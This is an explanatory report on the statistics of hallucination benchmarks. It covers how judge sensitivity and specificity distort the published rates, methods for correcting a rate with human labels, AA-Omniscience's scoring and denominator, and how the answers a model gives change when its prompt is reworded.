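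The AggreFact result may be too optimistic, however. As language models improve, they make fewer obvious errors, and a larger share of their remaining errors may resemble FaithBench's cases. If so, the judge misses a larger share of a good model's hallucinations than of a weak model's, which exaggerates the good model's lead.

FaithBench also shows that ranks depend on the definition of a hallucination, even with human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed fourth of the ten models when only unwanted passages counted, but seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition, which Vectara's leaderboard penalises. A buyer whose users welcome some background knowledge might prefer the ranking that counts only unwanted passages.

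The human labels are also uncertain. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.75 for the two clear categories, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category alongside "unwanted" and everything milder. The annotators had discussed their differences by then, and agreement before those discussions was sometimes as low as 0.

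### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues used these annotations to build a better judge. FaithJudge prompts a language model to judge a new summary, giving it the article, other summaries of the same article and the human notes on their hallucinations. To test the method, they withheld the notes on one of an article's ten summaries and supplied those on the other nine. The set had grown to 75 articles by then.

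With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for the same model without the annotated examples. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (a sensitivity of 81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (a specificity of 87%). The 84.0% excludes the disputed categories, where FaithJudge did worse, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones.

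To compare rankings, Tamber and colleagues counted inversions, which are pairs of models that two rankings place in opposite order. Ten models form 45 pairs. FaithJudge had 6 inversions against the human ranking when all three types of hallucination were counted, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard had 16. A random order would average 22.5 inversions, so the leaderboard matched the human ranking only somewhat better than chance.

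The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage because the human labels cover only difficult articles, which were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM-2.1-Open. The result also seems unstable. The table in the original FaithBench study, which uses the same definition of a hallucination, gives only 6 inversions between the human ranking and the leaderboard, and Bao and colleagues described the two as generally well aligned. The two studies used different sets of articles and different rules for combining the annotators' labels. Several of the ten models had similar rates, so small changes could reverse the order of many pairs.

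FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article it uses. Extending it to Vectara's 7,731 articles would require people to annotate several summaries of each one, so the larger leaderboard still uses a detector that needs no examples.

### From the judge's errors to the published rate

A published rate combines the hallucinations that the judge catches and the sound summaries that it wrongly flags. If t is the true rate, the real hallucinations are a share t of all summaries, and the judge catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The sound summaries are the remaining 1 − t, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

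observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 4% and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The observed rate is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96, or 5.1%. If the specificity is 97% instead, the observed rate is 6.1%. On 7,731 articles, the judge would in both cases flag 247 of the 309 real hallucinations, but false alarms would rise from 148 to 223. In the second case, 47% of flagged summaries would contain no hallucination.

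A one-point change in specificity moves the observed rate by 0.96 points here, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by 0.04. When hallucinations are rare, nearly all summaries are sound, so the observed rate depends far more on how often the judge flags sound summaries than on how often it misses hallucinations. Vectara's comparison of its detectors emphasises the improvement in sensitivity, but specificity has the larger effect on the rates at the top of its leaderboard.

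Solving the equation for the true rate gives

t = ( observed rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, GPT-5.4 nano's published hallucination rate of 3.1% would imply a true rate of 2.7% at 99% specificity, 1.4% at 98%, and 0.1% at 97%.

The leaderboard rules out some of these possibilities, at least for its best models. One model in the March 2026 table had a rate of 1.8%, which includes any false alarms. The detector must therefore have passed about 98% or more of that model's sound summaries, compared with 97.2% on the shorter meeting sources. It may be less accurate on other models' summaries.

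### Equal errors and unequal errors

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, its errors keep the models in order. The false-alarm terms cancel in a comparison, leaving

observed gap = ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 ) × true gap

If a judge detects 80% of hallucinated summaries and correctly passes 98% of faithful ones, a true gap of 1 percentage point between two models appears as 0.78 points. False alarms and missed hallucinations balance at a true hallucination rate of 9.1%. Models below that rate look worse than they are, and models above it look better.

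The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If two models have true rates of 4% and 5% on 7,731 articles, a perfect judge would separate them by 3.0 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. With this judge, their observed rates would be 5.1% and 5.9%, and the separation would fall to 2.1 standard errors. Halving the number of articles would reduce a perfect judge's separation by about as much.

The judge can reverse the order of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the judge passes 98% of the sound summaries by the model with the 5% rate, but only 97% of those by the better model, perhaps because the better model paraphrases more freely. The better model then has an observed rate of 6.1% against 5.9%, although its true rate is a full point lower. A difference in specificity of about 0.2 points, or one extra false alarm for every 500 sound summaries, would be enough to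 create Vectara's 0.2-point gap between two equally good models.

Length could plausibly cause such a difference. If each supported sentence had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, the judge would pass 98% of fully supported four-sentence summaries and 97% of six-sentence ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers among their 21 judges (correlations between relative length and verdict were about 0.01 or less), but those judges chose the better of two answers. A hallucination detector checks the whole text for any unsupported detail, so a longer summary creates more opportunities for error even if the detector isn't biased for or against length.

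Some direct evidence suggests that judges' errors vary by model. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries than the annotators did for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen in particular. Those three had the highest rates of unwanted hallucinations in the original FaithBench, so the error made the weakest models look better than they were. In the financial fine-tuning study described earlier, a detector mistook one model's faithful paraphrases for hallucinations.

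The length of the source also affects the measured rate. With HHEM-2.3's accuracy on the meeting summaries, a true rate of 4% would appear as 5.0% for the shorter sources and 4.1% for the longer ones. Vectara's leaderboard shows the opposite pattern, with higher rates for longer articles. If the detector makes similar errors on those articles, its errors do not explain the increase, and the models do hallucinate more on long articles.

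### Correcting a rate with human labels

A publisher can estimate the judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of summaries, and then put the estimates into the formula for the true rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after two researchers who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, together with an interval that covers the uncertainty from both the test and the labelled sample. In this report's terms, with r for the observed rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the standard error is

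SE = √( r(1 − r)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ) / ( Se + Sp − 1 )

Here n is the number of test items, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled summaries with and without a real hallucination. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly.)

For the model with a true rate of 4% and an observed rate of 5.1%, the uncorrected interval runs from 4.6% to 5.6%, which excludes the true rate. If people label 500 of its summaries and find hallucinations in 20, the corrected interval runs from 2.1% to 5.9%, nearly four times as wide. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, even with 480 sound summaries in the sample.

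The correction does not help much with close ranks. To bring the standard error of one model's rate down to 0.1 points, people would have to label about 37,000 summaries, even with unlimited test items and the best division of labels between sound and hallucinated summaries. Vectara's test has only 7,731 articles per model, so it would be less work for people to check every summary. If two models share the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the correction divides both the gap between their rates and its standard error by the same number, so an insignificant gap stays insignificant.

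Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It starts from the hallucination rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to the judge:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × ( judge's rate on full test − judge's rate in sample )

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. Suppose people find hallucinations in 4.0% of the 500 labelled summaries, while the judge flags 5.6% of that sample and 5.1% of the full test. The sample was apparently a little harder than the full test, so with a λ of 0.6 the estimate falls from 4.0% to 3.7%.

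For the example with 500 labels, the best choice of λ gives a standard error of about 0.65 points, compared with 0.97 for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Using the human labels alone gives 0.88, so in this case the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than not using the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches more generally and also favours prediction-powered inference for yes-or-no verdicts.

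Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the test. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works when the sample has too many hallucinations, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the test. FaithBench doesn't meet this condition because its sound summaries are also unusually hard to judge, and FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of them. A publisher who used that figure to correct the rates for ordinary summaries would reduce every observed rate below 13% to zero.

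### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an automatic judge to look for similar pairs across different reviewers of scientific papers, set such results to zero. The judge had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in the labelled sample (3.2%), so any observed rate below 3.2% became zero. The Wilson interval for that false-alarm rate is 1.1% to 9.0%. If a hallucination leaderboard set negative results to zero using such an imprecise estimate, all its best models could be tied at zero.

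The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth summaries, J is 0.29, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by about 3.5. On FaithBench, J is 0.03 and the factor is about 36.

Correction fails most seriously when a publisher uses one labelled sample for several models and the judge's accuracy differs from model to model. In the earlier example with true rates of 4% and 5%, the judge's lower specificity for the better model reversed the order. If the publisher assumes a specificity of 98% for both, the corrected rates are 5.2% for the better model and 5.0% for the worse one. The order is still wrong, and the false gap is larger than before the correction.

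Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with known correct answers. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was similar for the two models in mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67, but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. In biology, a comparison that used one set of sensitivity and specificity estimates for both models (shared calibration) put them in the wrong order with high confidence.

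Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. Sharing the calibration is unsafe if the interval excludes zero, and may still be unsafe if it includes zero, especially when the models are nearly tied. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage. This method requires people to label a sample of every model's output, which is a lot of work for a leaderboard with dozens of models.

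### Replacing the judge

Rerunning a judge cannot reveal errors that it makes every time, but replacing it can show how much the results depend on the choice of judge. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran this test on HalluLens, a benchmark with three closed-book tasks: short factual questions, questions that call for long answers, and questions about things that do not exist.

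The study compares 46 uncertainty estimators, which predict whether an answer is wrong from signs such as low word probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers. The researchers replaced the original judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with Qwen 2.5 72B but kept the same answers and uncertainty scores. The order of the estimators hardly changed. Across the nine combinations of task and model, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.906 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical order.

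The two judges agreed less on individual answers, giving the same yes-or-no label to only 72% of Mistral 7B's long answers. The ranking of estimators can stay the same despite this disagreement because every estimator is tested on the same answers and labels. Labeling mistakes that are unrelated to the estimators' scores make all the estimators look less accurate, much as equal judge errors shrink the gaps between models.

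This stability does not automatically extend to a ranking of language models, since each model writes its own answers and the judges may treat them differently. The counts that Agnimo and colleagues give for the short factual questions allow a small check. The table shows wrong answers as a share of the answers that each judge accepted for scoring, out of 2,000 per model:

| Model | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge |
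|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% of 1,767 | 89.6% of 1,489 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.9% of 1,923 | 84.0% of 1,718 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.2% of 1,955 | 85.3% of 1,870 |

Mistral 7B has the lowest rate under one judge and Llama 2 13B has it under the other, although both judges scored the same answers. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but the reversal comes entirely from the judges. It is partly due to their disagreement about which answers were abstentions. The Qwen judge excluded 282 of Llama 2 13B's answers, while the Llama judge excluded only 77. When wrong answers are counted as a share of all 2,000 questions, the three models have the same order under both judges.

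The test has other limits. It used three small models that were already old in 2026, and nobody had checked the Qwen judge against human labels. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. For the long answers, the test replaced only the final check and kept the same claims and retrieved evidence, so an entirely different judging system could have changed the results more.

Tamber and colleagues tried three judges on a grounded test of 511 responses per model, with the FaithJudge method each time. The number of responses that each judge counted as hallucinated was:

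| Model | o3-mini-high as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The three models were also the three judges, but none ranked itself above a model that both other judges ranked higher. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last. One judge reversed the order of the other two models, by a margin of two responses. The rates varied much more than the ranks. The judges put o3-mini-high's hallucination rate at 5.7%, 12.5% and 18.4% on the same responses.

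## AA-Omniscience: one pass, a shifting denominator and a revised question set

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. Judging answers in a closed-book test like this is easier than what Vectara's detector does, because the judge compares a short answer with a short reference answer instead of checking a whole summary against an article. Turning the verdicts into a percentage is harder. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and the best models now fail on so few that their rates have unusually wide error bars.

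### Questions, prompt and grader

The test began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it turned a vague question about a contract case into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

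The prompt includes the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The original grading instructions do not settle every borderline reply. Their examples include "100.2 million", graded correct when the reference is 100 million, and "28.1 million", graded only partially correct when the reference is 28. A grader has to choose which example to follow, and two graders could choose differently.

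The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the replies. The sampling temperature is 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for those that reason first, unless the developer recommends another setting.

### Three scores from four counts

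If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published scores are

accuracy = c / ( c + p + i + a )

net score = 100 × ( c − i ) / ( c + p + i + a )

hallucination rate = i / ( p + i + a )

The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 when it gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones.

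The denominator of AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate includes abstentions but not correct answers, so it equals the number of questions multiplied by (1 − accuracy) and shrinks as accuracy rises. Vectara's rate instead uses all the summaries a model produces, including summaries without hallucinations, and leaves out refusals.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions that it answered incorrectly, 12% or about 360. It failed to answer 21% correctly, or about 630, so its hallucination rate is 360/630, or about 57%. The standard error is

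√( 0.57 × 0.43 / 630 ) = 0.020

and the 95% margin is nearly 4 points either way. Because both published figures are rounded, the calculated rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63% even before sampling error.

The table below gives the same calculation for four other results. The launch figures come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The figures for Google's two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

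| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Questions in denominator | Hallucination rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | launch | 16% | 5,040 | 26% | ±1.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | launch | 36% | 3,840 | 48% | ±1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) | v1.1 | 48% | 1,560 | 4% | ±1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | v1.1 | 58% | 1,260 | 11% | ±1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum reasoning) | v1.1 | 79% | 630 | 57% | ±3.9 |

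Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. If its accuracy is close to that of the high setting, its margin is about ±1 point. This margin is narrower than Fable's partly because the denominator is twice as large, but mostly because a rate near zero has a smaller standard error than one near 50%. A future model with 90% accuracy would have only 300 questions in its denominator, and its margin would be ±5.6 points at Fable's hallucination rate.

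Results for a single field are even less precise. The six fields average 500 questions each in v1.1, which would leave about 105 in Fable's denominator and a margin of more than 9 points. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and GPT-5.1 in business, and advised readers to choose a model by field. The advice is sensible, but with about 1,000 questions per field, the net score of a model like Claude 4.1 Opus had a margin of about ±5 points in each field.

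### A different set of questions for each model

Models on this leaderboard take the same test, but each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. Argon's rate covers 1,560 questions and Fable's covers 630, so Fable correctly answered at least 930, or 60%, of the questions in Argon's rate. The two rates therefore do not measure how the models behave when they lack the same knowledge.

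This can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model answers 1,200 of the 3,000 questions correctly and 900 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 900. Its hallucination rate is 900/1,800, or 50%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 600 of the questions it had abstained on. The new model makes the same 900 mistakes, but its rate is now 900/1,200, or 75%. If the 600 new correct answers had replaced mistakes instead of abstentions, the rate would have fallen to 25%.

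A model can never lower its hallucination rate by answering a question instead of abstaining, because a wrong answer adds to the numerator and a correct one reduces the denominator. But it can lower its rate by abstaining on questions that it would have answered correctly. If the original model had abstained on 600 of the 1,200 questions it got right, its rate would have fallen from 50% to 900/2,400, or 37.5%, with the same number of wrong answers.

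On the current leaderboard, the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable depends on the denominator. Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which together imply that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and about 17% incorrectly. Fable answered 12% incorrectly. Fable therefore gave about 160 fewer wrong answers, despite its higher hallucination rate. A user who asks both models the same questions, without knowing in advance which ones they will get right, would receive fewer false statements from Fable.

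The changing denominator explains only a small part of the difference between Argon's hallucination rate of 4% and Carbon's 11%. Carbon's accuracy is 10 points higher, so its denominator is smaller. If Carbon had given only as many wrong answers as Argon, about 62, its rate would have been 4.9%. The remaining six points come from additional wrong answers.

A paired comparison of two hallucination rates would have to use only the questions that neither model answered correctly. Both models would then be judged on the same questions, but each pair would have its own set, and the results might not combine into a single ranking. The share of all questions answered incorrectly has the same denominator for every model, and readers can calculate it by subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

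### What ten repetitions measure

Jackson and colleagues defend the single pass by reporting that they ran a sample of models ten times each, and that the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005 for every model. They do not give the scale. On the published scale from −100 to 100, changing one answer out of 6,000 from unattempted to correct adds 0.017 points. If nine runs had the same score and the tenth differed by that one answer, the standard deviation would already be about 0.005. Staying below that would require ten practically identical runs, which is unlikely for models whose output is partly random. The figure more likely refers to the index before multiplication by 100, in which case 0.005 is half a point on the published scale.

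All ten runs used the same questions, so this half point covers the randomness in the answers and grading but not the choice of questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index at launch, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% incorrect. Each question therefore contributed +1 with probability 0.36, −1 with probability 0.31, and 0 otherwise. The variance of one question's score is

0.36 + 0.31 − 0.048² = 0.67

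and the standard error of the index is 100 × √(0.67/6,000), or 1.06 points. That gives a 95% interval from 2.7 to 6.9.

This standard error includes the randomness of a single run. Jackson and colleagues' figure allows for run-to-run variation of at most half a point, and removing that much leaves 0.93 points from the choice of questions, or a margin of ±1.8. Repeating the run would not reduce that part, so a single pass was a reasonable use of a limited budget. But the small standard deviation between runs does not mean that the score measures a model's knowledge in general to within half a point.

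The difference affects the launch claim that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had an index clearly above zero. Grok 4, the third of the three, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, so it also answered about 39% of the questions incorrectly. Its index was barely above zero, with a margin of about ±2.2, and a new set of similar questions could easily have put it below zero.

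Version 1.1 still uses a single pass but has half as many questions, so both kinds of chance error are about 1.4 times as large. If the agent wrote groups of questions from the same source, the true margins of error would be even wider.

### Which metric decides the order

The leader depends on the metric. The middle row of this table comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a later edition of the leaderboard that still used the 6,000 questions:

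| Edition | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (26%) |
| Later edition of v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning (4%) |

Judging by its name, MiniCPM5-1B has about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can answer few expert-level questions correctly, and it can reach a rate of 1% only by abstaining on nearly all the rest. In v1.1, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Abstaining this often could be useful in a product that looks up the answers the model lacks, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

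A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an accuracy of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. They add that no real model came close to this strategy, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The leading net scores are now so far above zero that such a program would no longer rank near the top on net score, but it would still rank first on hallucination rate.

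Jackson and colleagues designed the net score in response to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. The paper argues that hallucinations persist because training models to do well on such tests reinforces overconfidence.

Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns on average

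q − k(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, every guess is worthwhile. With the net score's penalty of one point, a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% sure. The prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore earn different scores because one treats 50% confidence as enough to answer and the other waits for 80%.

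The size of the penalty also affects the ranking. At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and 22% incorrectly. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored about −10 and Haiku about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point instead, which would put GPT-5 ahead by 14 points to 5. The order changes at a penalty of about 0.8 points, so which of the two models is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

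Errors in the published table can matter more than any of this. The announcement gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, a larger difference than its sampling margin. Artificial Analysis at one point listed both Claude 4.1 Opus (Reasoning) and Claude 4 Opus (Reasoning) at 0%, although the launch figure for Claude 4.1 Opus was 48%. A data error seems more likely than such a large change in behaviour. The grading instructions count an empty reply as not attempted, so a technical fault that produced only empty replies would give a hallucination rate of 0%.

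### A new grader and new questions

The grader has changed at least twice. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did, but they do not report by how much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later grader, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment.

The company reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests. In the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate counted for 4% of that index and accuracy for 8%. If the weights were still the same in August, a model's hallucination rate could have changed by nearly 25 points without moving the index by a full point. The largest change in the index, an increase of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2, may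 have had little to do with AA-Omniscience, because the same update replaced the graders of two other tests and revised a third.

A small change in grading can still affect a model's hallucination rate on this test. If a new grader marked 19 of Fable's partially correct answers as incorrect, Fable's rate would rise by 3 points. For Argon, 16 such changes would raise the rate from 4% to 5%. The general formulas for judge errors apply here too, with the complication that regrading an answer from incorrect to correct removes it from both the numerator and the denominator.

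In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models have lower net scores on the new set because the easy questions are gone.

Removing a question that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy but leaves every hallucination rate unchanged, because the question isn't in any model's hallucination denominator. Yet Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, to 4% in the company's v1.1 results four weeks later. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 48%, and its net score rose from 42 to 46. Over the same period, the hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning fell only from 51% to 50%.

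Argon's 11-point drop is about 13 times its standard error, so chance in the selection of questions does not explain it. The August change of grader does not explain it either, because it came before both results. The corrected questions may explain part of the drop. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong. Argon is cautious and had about 450 wrong answers on the old set, compared with about 1,130 for Astra, so such cases would make up a larger share of Argon's mistakes. Google may also have changed Argon, which was available only to selected users at the time. Artificial Analysis could separate these causes by publishing Argon's results on the questions that both versions share.

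The company supports its claim that the new test is stable mainly by comparing the test's public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, those scores should have been higher, so this is good evidence against widespread leakage at launch.

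The correlation between public and private scores is weaker evidence about close ranks, because a correlation across models of very different quality can be high even if many neighbours change places. With a correlation of 0.991, public scores typically deviate from the values predicted from private scores by 13% of the standard deviation of scores among models. If that standard deviation were 25 points, the typical deviation would be about 3.3 points, while the top three scores on the v1.1 leaderboard (67, 65 and 64) are within 3 points of each other. The agreement may also partly result from how the company picked the public questions. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues selected a public set on which models scored much as they did on the full set.

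Those top three scores all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings. In an unpaired comparison, the gap between 67 and 65 has a margin of about ±3.5 points. A paired comparison of two settings of the same model would probably have a much smaller margin, but it would need the results for each question.

### Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% and at 11%

Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% in its article of 28 October and 4% on its leaderboard. Both figures come from v1.1, so the change of questions cannot explain the difference. But the article describes the model with high reasoning, while the leaderboard entry is for medium reasoning. If the two settings have similar accuracy, the gap is more than six standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

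The evidence points to the reasoning setting as the cause of the difference, although Artificial Analysis does not say so outright. A change in the model at its public release is less likely, because *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) dates the lower figure to 7 November, and Google released Carbon to the public only on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Longer reasoning may more often lead the model to a candidate answer, which it then gives instead of abstaining.

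News reports have left out the reasoning setting. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon in its headline as the least likely to hallucinate, six days after Artificial Analysis placed it second to Argon at high reasoning. Voss gives the 4.2% without a setting and describes it as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions, but the denominator includes only the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly. If Carbon's accuracy at medium reasoning is also about 58%, it answered about 1.8% of all questions incorrectly.

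Even at medium reasoning, Carbon's first place is uncertain. Argon's rate also rounds to 4%, so the two differ by less than one point, and the margin of error on that difference is about ±1.5 points in an unpaired comparison.

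## Rewording the prompt: the study of prompt multiplicity

Every model on AA-Omniscience gets the same prompt, which asks for a bare answer and encourages abstention. Jackson and colleagues could have worded it in many other ways, such as by dropping the request for brevity or listing "I don't know" as an allowed reply. No version is the correct one, and people who later use the models will write their own prompts. The prompt is therefore one draw from a large set of reasonable wordings, much as the questions are one draw from a large set of reasonable questions, but the usual standard error covers only the draw of questions.

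### The same rate from different mistakes

Earlier researchers had reworded the prompts of hallucination benchmarks, found that overall accuracy barely moved, and left it there. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, looked at the individual answers instead. A small example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two prompts:

| Questions | Prompt A | Prompt B |
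|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong (same answer) |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | right | wrong |

The model's hallucination rate is 30% under both prompts, but the two sets of three mistakes have only question 6 in common. The model gets seven answers right under each prompt, but only five questions right under both. A second model that fails on questions 6, 7 and 8 under both prompts also has a rate of 30%. A user who rewords the questions and compares the responses will find four doubtful answers from the first model and none from the second.

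Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity, and they distinguish errors that depend on the prompt's wording ("randomness") from errors that persist across wordings. On a medical question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when they shuffled the options. The instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Asking again can reveal random errors, but detecting persistent ones requires an outside source.

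### How the study measured consistency

The study covers 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, all old by current standards. Its eight benchmarks use multiple-choice or true/false questions. The main three are TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Med-HALT (medical questions) and Wiki-FACTOR (choosing the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage).

The researchers changed the prompts in whatever way each benchmark allowed. TruthfulQA's prompt begins with six sample questions and answers, which they put in 50 orders. They put Med-HALT's answer options in 20 orders and used ten automatic paraphrases for Wiki-FACTOR. They counted the option with the highest average word probability as the model's answer. This method involves no random sampling, so any change in an answer comes from the prompt.

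Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice on a single question. If 18 of 20 prompts give one answer and two give another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the split is 17 to three, it falls to 0.75. Ganesh and colleagues set the threshold for a stable answer at 0.8, so a Med-HALT answer can still count as stable if two prompts give a different answer, but not if three do. They count an unstable answer as randomness even if it is correct under the benchmark's standard prompt.

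The table gives average accuracy, its standard deviation across prompts, and ambiguity for two of the models:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 13B Chat: accuracy | Ambiguity | Llama 3 8B Instruct: accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 50.3% ± 1.1 | 47.1% | 48.4% ± 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Med-HALT | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |

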